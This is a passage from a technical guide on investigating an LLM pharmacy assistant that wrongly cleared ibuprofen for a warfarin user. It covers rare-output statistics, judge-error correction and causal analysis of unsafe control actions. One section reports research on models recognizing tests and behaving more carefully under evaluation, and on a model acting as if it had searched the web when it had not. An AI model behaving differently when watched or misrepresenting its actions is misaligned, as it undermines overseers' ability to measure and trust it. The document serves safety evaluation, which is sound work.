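If none of $n$ runs produces the hazardous output, the highest propensity $p$ consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is about $3/n$. This is the *rule of three*. It simplifies the calculation behind the 13.9 percent figure, which set $(1-p)^n$ equal to 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $(1-p)^n$ is about $-np$, so $p$ is about $3/n$. With 300 safe runs, the limit is 1 percent, and with 2,000 it is 0.15 percent. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 safe runs.

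*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. It also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search for side effects was, because finding none does not show that a treatment is harmless. For a language model, that means asking whether the judge would have noticed a hazardous reply.

When some replies are hazardous, the relative error of the estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of their number, so 25 hazardous replies give a typical error of 20 percent of the rate, and 100 give 10 percent. At a propensity of 1 percent, an investigator needs about 10,000 runs to collect 100 hazardous replies. At 0.1 percent, 2,000 runs produce two on average and none at all about 14 percent of the time. Confirming a fix can take even more runs, because the investigator has to compare two small rates.

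The investigator should also choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping at the first hazardous reply tends to inflate the estimated propensity.

### Checking the judge

Few investigators can have experts read tens of thousands of replies, so they often use a second language model as the judge. Its *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of hazardous replies that it flags, and its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of safe replies that it passes. If the true rate is $\theta$, the share of replies it flags is

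$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose a judge flags 95 percent of hazardous replies and passes 99 percent of safe ones, and the true rate of hazardous replies is 1 percent. The judge will correctly flag 0.95 percent of all replies and wrongly flag another 0.99 percent, for a total of 1.94 percent. It classifies about 99 percent of replies correctly, but its estimate is nearly double the true rate. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the judge flags 1.1 percent of replies, about eleven times the true rate.

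Good agreement with human reviewers is therefore not enough. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that compare two systems using uncorrected judge scores. These studies often found differences that did not exist, and with many measures of agreement, the risk of such false findings was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly.

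Rearranging the equation gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

In the example, the correction gives (0.0194 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.01, which is the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction in simulations with a much worse judge, which wrongly accepted 30 percent of bad answers and rejected 10 percent of good ones. The usual 95 percent interval, calculated from the raw scores, almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time.

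However, the investigator has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from replies that people have labeled, and this adds uncertainty. Each of the three measured shares has its own variance: $V_p = \hat p(1-\hat p)/n$ for $n$ judged replies, $V_0 = \hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)/m_0$ for $m_0$ labeled safe replies, and $V_1 = \hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)/m_1$ for $m_1$ labeled hazardous ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

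$$\frac{V_p + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,V_0 + \hat\theta^2\,V_1}{\left(\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)\right)^2}$$

When the hazard is rare, the middle term dominates. In the example, 2,000 judged replies and 200 labeled replies of each kind give an estimate of 1 percent with a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, so the estimate is nearly useless. With 4,000 labeled safe replies, the error falls to about 0.4 points, but labeling that many takes about twice as much reading as having people check all 2,000 original replies.

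For a rare hazard, it is more efficient to have the judge screen the replies and an expert read every one it flags, about 39 in the example. The expert removes the false alarms, and the investigator can divide the remaining rate by the judge's sensitivity to account for hazardous replies the judge missed. A random check of the unflagged replies won't measure that sensitivity well. If a pharmacist reads 300 of them and finds nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, up to 1 percent of all unflagged replies could still be hazardous. The investigator needs to test the judge on replies that experts already know to be hazardous, which may have to come from other contexts where such replies are more common.

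Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of hazardous replies differs between the test set and the new set, as long as the judge misclassifies hazardous and non-hazardous replies at the same rates in both. Prediction-powered inference, the correction that Arawjo recommends, can become biased in that situation. Neither correction helps if the new replies are harder for the judge to classify than the test replies, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that more labels would not remove this problem. After correction for judge errors, that study's interval for the difference in rates between two sets of prompts ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to show which set had the higher rate.

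The annotators' labels can be wrong too. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a judge's score then measures agreement with the annotators rather than accuracy. In the pharmacy case, two pharmacists could label the test replies separately and settle their disagreements before anyone scores the judge. Reports should also give the uncorrected rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within agreed limits, uses the uncorrected rate as its main result because its judge flags too much, and uses the corrected rate to see how much those errors matter.

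### The rate, its interval and the pharmacy results

The interval around a measured rate gives the range of propensities consistent with the data. Textbooks often teach the interval $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which works badly for rare events. For 2 hazardous replies in 2,000, it runs from −0.04 to 0.24 percent. For no hazardous replies, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the output is impossible. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time.

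They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. It never goes below zero, and it extends further above a small measured rate than below it. The formula assumes independent samples, so it suits repeated runs of one context. For several runs of each of many contexts, Bowyer and colleagues favor a Bayesian model that includes the differences between them.

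The pharmacy investigators run the customer's conversation 2,000 times in each of three conditions, and a pharmacist checks every reply that the judge flags.

| Snapshot | Interaction leaflet | Hazardous replies | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Missed by the search | 24 | 1.2% | 0.81% to 1.78% |
| Old | Supplied | 2 | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.36% |
| New | Missed by the search | 6 | 0.3% | 0.14% to 0.65% |

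On the old snapshot, the assistant gives the dangerous answer about 12 times as often without the leaflet as with it, though the leaflet does not prevent it entirely. The earlier 20 reruns, all of them safe, included the leaflet. At a propensity of 0.1 percent, 20 reruns would all be safe 98 percent of the time. Without the leaflet, the new snapshot's rate is a quarter of the old one's, and the intervals for the two rates do not overlap. If the investigators had tested the assistant through the alias, they would have seriously underestimated the propensity on the day of the incident.

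The chain's customers ask about 50,000 such questions a month, and the search misses the leaflet for 10 percent of them. On the old snapshot this gives

$$5{,}000 \times 0.012 + 45{,}000 \times 0.001 = 60 + 45 = 105$$

hazardous answers a month. If both rates were at the bottom of their intervals the total would be about 50, and if both were at the top it would be about 250. Most of these answers will not put anyone in the hospital, since some customers will ask a pharmacist anyway or never take the ibuprofen.

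The figure of 105 is also accurate only if the propensities measured in one customer's conversation hold across 50,000 conversations with different wordings. The interval does not account for error in this assumption, and the rewording results show that the error can be large. The investigators should treat 105 as a first estimate until they have tested the model on a random sample of real questions.

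### Outputs too rare to count

At a propensity of 1 in 100,000, an investigator would need about 10 million runs to see 100 hazardous replies. Outputs this rare can still reach many people if the assistant handles enough requests. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They generated one reply to each request by always choosing the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 replies at temperature 1.

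| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, most probable tokens | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to judge errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63 percent of requests, even if the model produced no harmful replies. Olmo's low figure suggests that the false alarm rate was below about 2 in 100,000, at least for its replies. If the judge was equally accurate on the other models' replies, false alarms explain little of the result for the two Llama models or Qwen.

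**Importance sampling.** To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, and then correct for the alteration. For $k$ replies $x_i$ drawn from the copy in context $c$, the estimated propensity is

$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the reply under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the copy, and $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the travel assistant gives dangerous directions once in 1,000 replies and the copy gives them half the time. If each dangerous reply is 500 times as probable under the copy, it counts as 1/500. A thousand samples from the copy contain about 500 dangerous replies, which add up to 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.1 percent. More than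 a third of the time, a thousand samples from the original would contain no dangerous replies.

To make the copy, the researchers compare the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, on safe and unsafe examples. They add the average difference to the activations while the model runs to push it toward unsafe replies. If the push is too strong, the copy writes replies that the original would almost never write, so those replies get tiny weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. To avoid this, the researchers mix the copy with the original, or let the copy write only the first tokens and the original write the rest.

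The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate propensities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless questions. It requires the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. It can also underestimate the propensity if the altered copy rarely goes wrong in one of the ways the original does.

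**Extreme-value forecasting.** Jones and colleagues address the range of contexts instead. A developer may have tested 1,000 questions and want to know the highest propensity among the 100,000 that users will ask. They found that the top of the distribution often follows a regular pattern. If one question in $n$ has a propensity of at least $Q(n)$, then for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

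The method estimates the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest propensities in the test, then extends the line. Suppose one tested question in 100 has a propensity of at least 0.1 percent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.5 percent. The value of $-\log Q$ falls from 6.9 to 5.3, which is 0.77 times as large. Multiplying by 0.77 again gives a forecast of 1.7 percent for the worst question in 10,000, and a further multiplication gives 4.4 percent for the worst in 100,000.

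They can also forecast the chance of at least one hazardous output across $n$ questions with propensities $p_i$:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This can be close to 1 even when every single propensity is low.

The method was tested on Claude models, using up to 1,000 test questions to make forecasts for up to 90,000. In forecasts of the highest probability that a model would produce a fixed harmful sentence, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data. The forecasts assume that future users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

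The lower-compute version requires token probabilities, which many services do not return. Without them, an investigator can use repeated sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, repeated sampling had an average error of a factor of about 1.5, but it took at least a million replies.

**Multilevel splitting.** Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break one very rare event into a series of more common ones. They give each internal state of the model a score $s$ for how close it is to producing a chosen token, and set rising thresholds $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_K$, where reaching $L_K$ means the model produces it. With $L_0$ low enough to include every state, the probability is

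$$P(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, multiplying the probabilities gives one in a million. At each step, the software discards the states below the threshold, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly, so that it always has enough states to estimate the next step's probability. It draws the changes from a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs, which keeps the copies close to states the model could reach.

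The tests covered events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, using reference figures from about 4.3 billion runs. Older methods that search through possible inputs often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. The new sampler was usually more accurate than the best older method based on activations, but its errors varied more from one token to another. The activation-based method tended to overestimate, and it scored better when the measure penalized underestimates heavily, so a safety investigator might prefer it.

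This is still a laboratory method, tested on models with one to four layers. The hazardous event was a single token rather than a whole piece of advice. The randomness came from the input, since the model always chose its most probable token. The method also requires access to the model's activations.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting sampled replies | The propensity in one context, or a deployment rate | Ordinary access |
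| Importance sampling | A very low propensity in one context | Model weights |
| Extreme-value forecasting | The highest propensities among many contexts | Token probabilities, or ordinary access with many more samples |
| Multilevel splitting | The chance that a random input leads to one chosen token | Activations |

The pharmacy investigators have only ordinary access to the two snapshots. Counting hazardous replies is enough to estimate how often they occur, since the investigators saw two even at the lowest of their three rates.

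### Tests, real conversations and complaints

A precise estimate can still be wrong if the model behaves differently in the test than it did with customers. Models can sometimes recognize a test and may then behave more carefully. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognizes tests by asking a separate copy of the model to identify them from transcripts. It picked out 98.9 to 100 percent of the conventional tests and wrongly labeled 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

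A model may be able to recognize a test without considering whether it is in one, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit mentions of an evaluation. They found such mentions in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs in two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. This check misses any recognition that the model does not write down.

An investigator who reruns the customer's exact context largely avoids the problem, because the model receives the same text as before. The problem can recur if someone writes new questions or adds a note such as "safety test" to the system prompt.

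Test questions can also differ from real use. Developers often collect prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, which helps them find faults but not estimate how common those faults are. Williams and colleagues instead reran real ChatGPT conversations. They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that point, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it. After the new model's release, they graded its real replies the same way and compared the rates of misbehavior. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

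The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For types of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the reruns predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the collections of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the reruns were no better overall than assuming the rates were the same as the previous model's, partly because many had barely changed.

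The largest error was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The reruns predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the rerun system and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

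Outsiders without access to private logs can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. A deployer has an advantage because it holds its own users' conversations. For agents, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach that reruns recorded cases with a new model and the stored tool results.

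The pharmacy chain could take 2,000 random questions about drug interactions from its logs and run each one once on the old snapshot. It did not store the leaflet text, so it would have to repeat the searches. The result would replace the assumption that every customer's question carries the same risk as the injured customer's. But the sample would be too small to reveal very rare faults. Williams and colleagues note that even a million conversations would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10 million.

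A deployer that learns of incidents only through complaints will usually underestimate the rate of hazardous answers. Customers who are unharmed have little reason to complain, and those who are harmed may not connect the bleeding with the assistant's advice. If customers complained about one hazardous answer in 50, the chain would hear of about two a month. Dividing those two by 50,000 questions would give a rate of 0.004 percent, compared with the 0.21 percent estimated from sampling. News coverage could also increase complaints even if the assistant hasn't changed.

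According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under regulatory guidance, drug companies should not calculate the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports. If the side effect never appeared in the trials, they should apply the rule of three to the number of patients studied, which gives an upper limit on the frequency. Because that limit depends on the size of the trials, small trials can make a rare side effect look more common than it is. A chain that has received two complaints should likewise use them to choose which conversations to rerun, and estimate the rate from the reruns.

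## Stating the unsafe control action

The pharmacy investigators know roughly how often the assistant gives the dangerous answer. In the third CAST step, they must identify each component's unsafe control actions (UCAs). The answer the customer received fits this step, but it was one draw among many. A propensity of 1.2 percent doesn't fit because it is a rate, not an action. The five-part form for a UCA comes from the published method, but applying it to a rate takes some reasoning beyond that method.

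### Controller, actuator or controlled process

Analysts who have applied STPA to AI systems place the model differently in the control structure. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to a tool they built, which uses a language model to draft hazard analyses. They treat the model as a controller, alongside the software that checks its drafts, the gate that blocks flawed reports, and the engineer on call. Barrett and colleagues put the AI inside the controlled process, with human staff as the controller. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent at an AI company is both a controller of the company's code and a process controlled by engineers and a safety team. Carlucci and colleagues add that other analysts could plausibly draw a different structure from the same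 sources.

The choice depends largely on which part of the system the analyst is studying. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and drew separate boundaries around development and use. While developers are building an image generator, they control the model. A learning algorithm that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas, with no person in between, is a controller. The third system warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. The warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but the system controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to use it.

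By that test, the pharmacy assistant's reply looks like feedback, since the customer is free to ignore it. Leveson and Thomas also say that influence alone is not control, which they associate with purposeful decisions, authority and, typically, better information. The assistant has no authority over the customer. But it is reasonable to treat its advice as a control action, because the chain deployed it to guide customers' use of medicines, and customers ask because they expect it to have better information than they do.

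An analyst who treats the assistant's answer as feedback instead of a control action loses little. Leveson and Thomas point out that if an analyst draws a control action as feedback, the same scenario turns up later, in the search for feedback problems. The customer would then be the controller, their unsafe action would be taking ibuprofen while on warfarin, and the assistant's answer would be the reason they took it. The drawback is that the first unsafe action listed would be the injured person's.

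A model can also be an *actuator*, the part of a control loop that carries out a controller's decision. Leveson notes that actuators may now be software. The assistant would be an actuator if a separate program had looked up the two drugs, decided they were unsafe together, and used the model only to put that decision into words. The investigator would then ask why a correct decision reached the customer in the wrong form. In the pharmacy case, no other program makes the decision, so the assistant is a controller in relation to the customer. It is also part of the controlled process in relation to the chain and the developer.

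### Where the rate belongs

An unsafe control action (UCA) needs a source that provides or withholds something. Nobody provides or withholds a propensity, and a propensity can't come too late or stop too soon. It is more like an aircraft's wheels skidding, which the brake computer has to detect but which isn't one of its control actions.

The rate can still appear in two parts of the analysis. For the assistant, the propensity describes the control algorithm, because the assistant selects its reply by sampling. The propensity therefore belongs among the reasons for the dangerous answer.

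The deployment rate is a state of the process that the chain controls, and the chain's process model should include it. The rate can be part of an unsafe control action (UCA) by the chain, because running the assistant might be acceptable at one rate and unsafe at another.

A UCA's context differs from the model's context, which is the text the model received. Telling a customer on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe is dangerous whether or not the search supplied the leaflet. The missing leaflet is therefore a possible cause of the UCA. Including it in the UCA's wording would imply that the same advice is acceptable when the leaflet is present.

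### Four wordings for the pharmacy case

In the table, H-1 is the hazard from the pharmacy case, which is advice that a dangerous drug combination is safe. A "false clearance" is an answer that gives such advice.

| | Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False clearance | The assistant | provides | clearance to take ibuprofen | when the customer takes warfarin | [H-1] |
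| Continued operation | The chain | provides | access to the assistant for drug-interaction questions | while it has no measured rate of false clearances, or the rate is above its limit | [H-1] |
| Unannounced change | The developer | provides | a new snapshot through the alias | when it has not notified the companies that use the alias | [H-1] |
| Missing check | The chain | does not provide | a check on answers before customers see them | while the assistant answers drug-interaction questions | [H-1] |

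The **false clearance** wording is closest to ordinary CAST practice because it describes something that happened on a particular day. It leads to recommendations about the assistant, such as repairing the search, rewriting the system prompt or asking the developer to retrain the model.

On its own, however, a statement of the unsafe control action encourages what Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, call the person approach to error, which attributes an accident to a fault in an individual. For an AI agent, the main remedy under this approach is more training. Bellay and colleagues prefer to treat such errors as unavoidable but manageable, and to look at the agent's role and its connections with the rest of the system. Ezell and colleagues similarly describe an agent's error as the factor closest to an incident, but say it arises from other factors.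 An investigator who writes down only the false clearance may never ask why the chain let this assistant answer such questions.

When the unsafe control action is continued operation, the controller is the chain, and the wording covers two situations that an investigator should distinguish. If the chain never measured the rate, that omission is the context. Leveson and Thomas allow the context to include previous actions, and under their worst-case assumption an unknown rate could be high. If the chain did have a limit, the context is the actual rate, whatever the chain believed. Suppose its limit was 0.1 percent and its tests suggested a rate of 0.05 percent, but the true rate was 0.21 percent. The chain was above its limit, and its mistaken belief was a cause.

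Carlucci and colleagues write safety constraints in three layers, which suggests a fuller recommendation than measuring the rate and acting on it. The chain should keep the rate below its limit. If the rate exceeds the limit, the chain should detect this and send the questions to a pharmacist. After an injury, it should also find and warn other customers who received the same advice. This last task is easy to overlook, even though the investigators first estimated that there were 105 such answers a month.

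If the analysis uses only this wording, it leaves out the customer. The same sentence could describe a chain whose assistant had never hurt anyone, and it doesn't explain what the assistant told this customer or why.

A developer that moves a model alias without telling the deployer creates much the same problem as a control structure Leveson and Thomas describe, in which two controllers act on the same process but neither controls the other or communicates with it. Each can act quickly, but may make wrong assumptions about what the other is doing. Carlucci and colleagues note that a model upgrade can change an agent's behavior overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the old model. When Tetteh and colleagues analyzed their own tool, the hazards included a model call that nobody logged and two results attributed to different model versions without anyone noticing. Their remedy was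 to record the model and version for every run.

Investigators here would recommend that the developer give notice before it moves an alias, or that the chain use a fixed snapshot. But this developer moved the alias only after the incident, so the change doesn't explain the injury, and CAST would not record it as an unsafe action for this loss. It belongs in an STPA or among the investigators' suggestions for future improvements.

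A check that doesn't exist can't be a controller, so the source of the unsafe control action is whoever could have added the check, in this case the chain. If a filter had existed and let the answer through, the source would be the filter, and the control action it did not provide would be blocking the reply. If a pharmacist reviewed answers only after customers had read them, the type would be "too late". Carlucci and colleagues give a similar example, in which a safety team stops an AI agent after it has produced harmful output. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their internal agents' work after a session ends.

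The recommendation is to check answers before customers see them. If the investigators recommend nothing else, the assistant will keep producing false clearances at the same rate, and safety will depend on the check. A human check may also be less reliable than it looks. Carlucci and colleagues argue that people who read an agent's explanation along with its code tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They inferred this from how the work is organized and did not test it. Still, a pharmacist might be similarly influenced by seeing "yes, you can take both" before looking at the customer's medicines. The chain could show the pharmacist the question and the list of medicines before the assistant's answer.

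### A hazard visible only across patients

Several of these wordings can apply to one real incident, as in the case of the hospital risk-scoring model that Walsh and Schulker analyzed for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They define the loss as death or injury, and the hazard as a system that did not enroll high-risk patients in the extra-care program.

This hazard would have been hard to see in any one patient's record. A low score looked the same whether the patient was fairly healthy or was seriously ill but had made few insurance claims. The gap in sickness between Black and white patients emerged only when a later analysis compared those already in the program. That gap suggested that other Black patients with serious needs had not got into it.

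Walsh and Schulker give each component a role in the loss and reasons for it.

| Component | Role in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the program | It was in effect predicting insurance claims |
| Doctors | Did not assign those patients either | The model made automatic assignments, and the doctors trusted it and had a similar bias |
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for medical need | They could not see how the model worked and had no feedback on its effectiveness in use |
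| Engineers | Chose the stand-in | They had limited medical and social knowledge, no better measure and no feedback from use |

The algorithm's role resembles the assistant's false clearance, and the administrators' role resembles the chain's decision to keep the assistant running. The hospital sent patients above the 55th percentile to doctors for evaluation if they had missed automatic entry. The doctors could have caught some of the patients the model had scored too low, but this check did not work. The engineers' choice was a flaw in the original design, not an unannounced change. An investigator of a language model may need an equivalent entry for the developer if the evidence points to training.

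Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations. An analysis of the algorithm alone would probably have led to one of them, which is to predict something other than claims, such as the number of active chronic conditions. The other three depend on the people around the algorithm: to include medical experts and diverse panels in design and review, to publish the algorithm's decisions with patients' identities removed, and to try other ways of dividing the work between doctors and the algorithm. For example, the algorithm could recommend patients to a doctor or audit the doctor's decisions. Walsh and Schulker warn that these arrangements would help only if the doctors did not share the algorithm's bias.

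They do not report in their slides whether the hospital adopted the recommendations, so the case is not evidence that the recommendations work. It also involved no repeated sampling, because the pattern was in differences between patients. But it shows that a CAST analysis can start from a pattern and still assign each controller its own unsafe control action (UCA). In a separate review of 100 AI incidents, Walsh and Schulker found that neither the losses nor the hazards were specific to AI, although the UCAs might be.

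### Recording the answer and the chain's decision together

For an incident like the pharmacy case, the best solution is to record the dangerous answer and the deployer's decision as separate UCAs. CAST has room for both, since MIT OpenCourseWare's format lists the unsafe control actions of each component. If the chain had not measured the rate before the incident, the two entries would be:

- The assistant provides clearance to take ibuprofen when the customer takes warfarin [H-1].
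- The pharmacy chain provides access to the assistant for drug-interaction questions while it has no measured rate of false clearances [H-1].

The propensity is then one of the reasons for the assistant's action, and the unknown rate is a gap in the chain's process model. The missing check is another unsafe control action by the chain.

The weak point of this proposal is that an investigator could write "no measured rate" after almost any accident involving a language model. The entry is useful only if measuring would probably have revealed the problem. Suppose the chain had tested 300 random questions before launch. If the rates from this customer's conversation hold for other customers, the deployment rate was about 0.21 percent, and the chance of seeing no false clearances would have been

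$$(1-0.0021)^{300} \approx 0.53$$

A test of that size would therefore have missed the problem more often than not. With 2,000 questions, the chance of missing it falls to about 1.5 percent. If the chain had run the smaller test, the investigator could no longer write that the chain had no measured rate. The UCA would instead be that the chain kept the assistant running based on a test too small to show that the rate was below its limit.

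The proposal would be harder to apply if the chain had set a limit, tested the assistant thoroughly and stayed below it. The false clearance would stay on the list because a customer was hospitalized, but the decision to keep the assistant running would be acceptable by the chain's own standard. The investigator would then have to ask whether the limit was too high. Rismani and colleagues count a developer's choice of the wrong threshold for a safety filter as a UCA, and an investigator could treat a badly chosen limit the same way, with the person who set it as the source. The investigator should judge the limit by what that person could have known at the time, since otherwise any accident would be taken as proof that the limit was wrong.

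Sometimes only one entry applies. If a routine check finds a high rate before anyone is hurt, there is no particular answer to explain, so the chain's decision can be the only entry. If the chain's limit was defensible, the false clearance may be listed without the chain's decision, although the chain may still have had other flaws, such as the missing check.

### Setting a tolerable rate

Writing "above its limit" in a UCA assumes somebody has set a limit. STPA has no formula for choosing one, but some choices are better than others.

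The chain should set the limit as a number of answers as well as a percentage. Suppose it tolerates at most 5 false clearances among its 50,000 questions a month, which is 0.01 percent. If the number of questions doubled, a limit stated only as a percentage would allow 10. The chain also has to be able to check the limit. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 test runs without a false clearance to show that the rate is no higher than 0.01 percent.

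An average can also hide a group at much higher risk. The old snapshot, at about 0.21 percent, would have met a limit of 0.25 percent for all customers. But for the one customer in ten whose search missed the leaflet, the rate was 1.2 percent, nearly five times the limit. The hospital's algorithm had a similar problem, since it harmed one group more than the rest. The chain should therefore set separate limits for groups or situations it has reason to think are riskier.

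The right number also depends on what customers would do without the assistant. If they would otherwise guess, an assistant that is occasionally wrong might still prevent injuries. If the chain could easily send every warfarin question to a pharmacist, any false clearance from the assistant on those questions would be hard to justify.

Staff could get used to harm and come to treat a limit of five false clearances a month as permission for five. The limit might also rise over time. Carlucci and colleagues describe how controls can weaken through changes that each seem reasonable, such as granting exceptions, removing monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leaving review requirements the same while the workload grows. The same pressures can weaken several controls at once. Carlucci and colleagues drew this pattern from an analysis of public documents and have not confirmed that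 it happens inside AI companies.

The risk is real, but a chain without a limit also accepts some rate of dangerous answers, usually without knowing the rate. A chain that sets a limit can reduce the risk by treating the limit as the point where it must act, and by investigating every false clearance it learns of, even below the limit. Raising the limit should require a written reason. Similarly, the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues won't email a report with unresolved errors or export it as a PDF unless an engineer gives a written justification, which the tool records.

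A developer could point to the chain's UCA and blame the accident on the chain as the deployer. Leveson's management version of the control loop assigns responsibility to a controller, represents its authority by the control actions it is given, and uses feedback to hold it accountable. An investigator can use this to ask what each company was able to do and what it could have known. The chain could repair the search, add a check or switch the assistant off, but only the developer could retrain the model, and it may not have known that the chain's search was missing leaflets.

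If the developer's tests had revealed false clearances and the developer told nobody, the investigator should add a UCA for the developer, such as "The developer does not provide a warning about false clearances when deployers use the model for medical advice [H-1]". Rismani and colleagues see tracing harms to the people who can reduce them as one of the main benefits of STPA for AI. But the investigator can't use the measured rates to divide the blame between the companies. Either a better search or a better model would prevent many of the same false clearances, so each company could claim that the other should have prevented them.

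It may be unclear who has the authority to decide how many dangerous answers are acceptable. Carlucci and colleagues found similar gaps when they modeled a generic AI company from public documents. The documents named no person or team to carry out four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model. They named someone who could expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. The companies may have filled these gaps internally without saying so. Barrett and colleagues describe a wider version of the problem, in which no single company or government feels responsible for setting safety constraints, or they can't agree on what those should be.

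A regulator might eventually set a limit for medical advice from chatbots, but a written limit isn't enough. Before the Moerdijk explosion, Dutch regulators relied on companies to identify their own shortcomings. According to Leveson, in annual inspections the regulators checked that Shell had the right documents, made a few spot checks on whether it used them, and let some possible violations pass.

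The chain's managers already decide whether the assistant runs, so they have the authority to set a stricter limit than the law requires without waiting for a regulator. They could give a senior pharmacist the power to suspend the assistant when it exceeds that limit, without first asking the team responsible for its sales. If nobody at the chain had that power on the day of the incident, the investigators should record this as a flaw in the control structure.

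## Tracing the rate to its causes and checking the fix

The pharmacy investigators have recorded the dangerous answer as an unsafe control action by the assistant and listed its propensity to give such answers as one of the reasons. They now have to explain that propensity. Investigators using CAST are expected to look for such reasons, but the method has no procedure for testing them by experiment, so the statistics in this section come from other fields.

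### Changing one factor at a time

A *contrast test* measures the effect of one suspected factor. The investigator runs the context many times with the factor and many times without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares the rates of hazardous replies. The pharmacy investigators have already done this for the leaflet. On the old snapshot, 24 of 2,000 replies were hazardous without the leaflet and 2 of 2,000 were hazardous with it.

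If the leaflet had no effect, each of the 26 hazardous replies would have been equally likely to occur in either condition. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 2 arising by chance would then be about 1 in 100,000, so the leaflet almost certainly had an effect.

Removing a factor can unintentionally change other things too. Removing the leaflet, for example, also shortens the context, which might affect the answer. A third condition, with an unrelated leaflet of similar length, would show whether the warning itself causes the difference. The same design works for a line in the system prompt, the customer's wording, the temperature or the model version.

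Investigators who test a long list of factors will probably find a false cause. Suppose they test 20 factors that have no effect, and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that at least one factor looks like a cause is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

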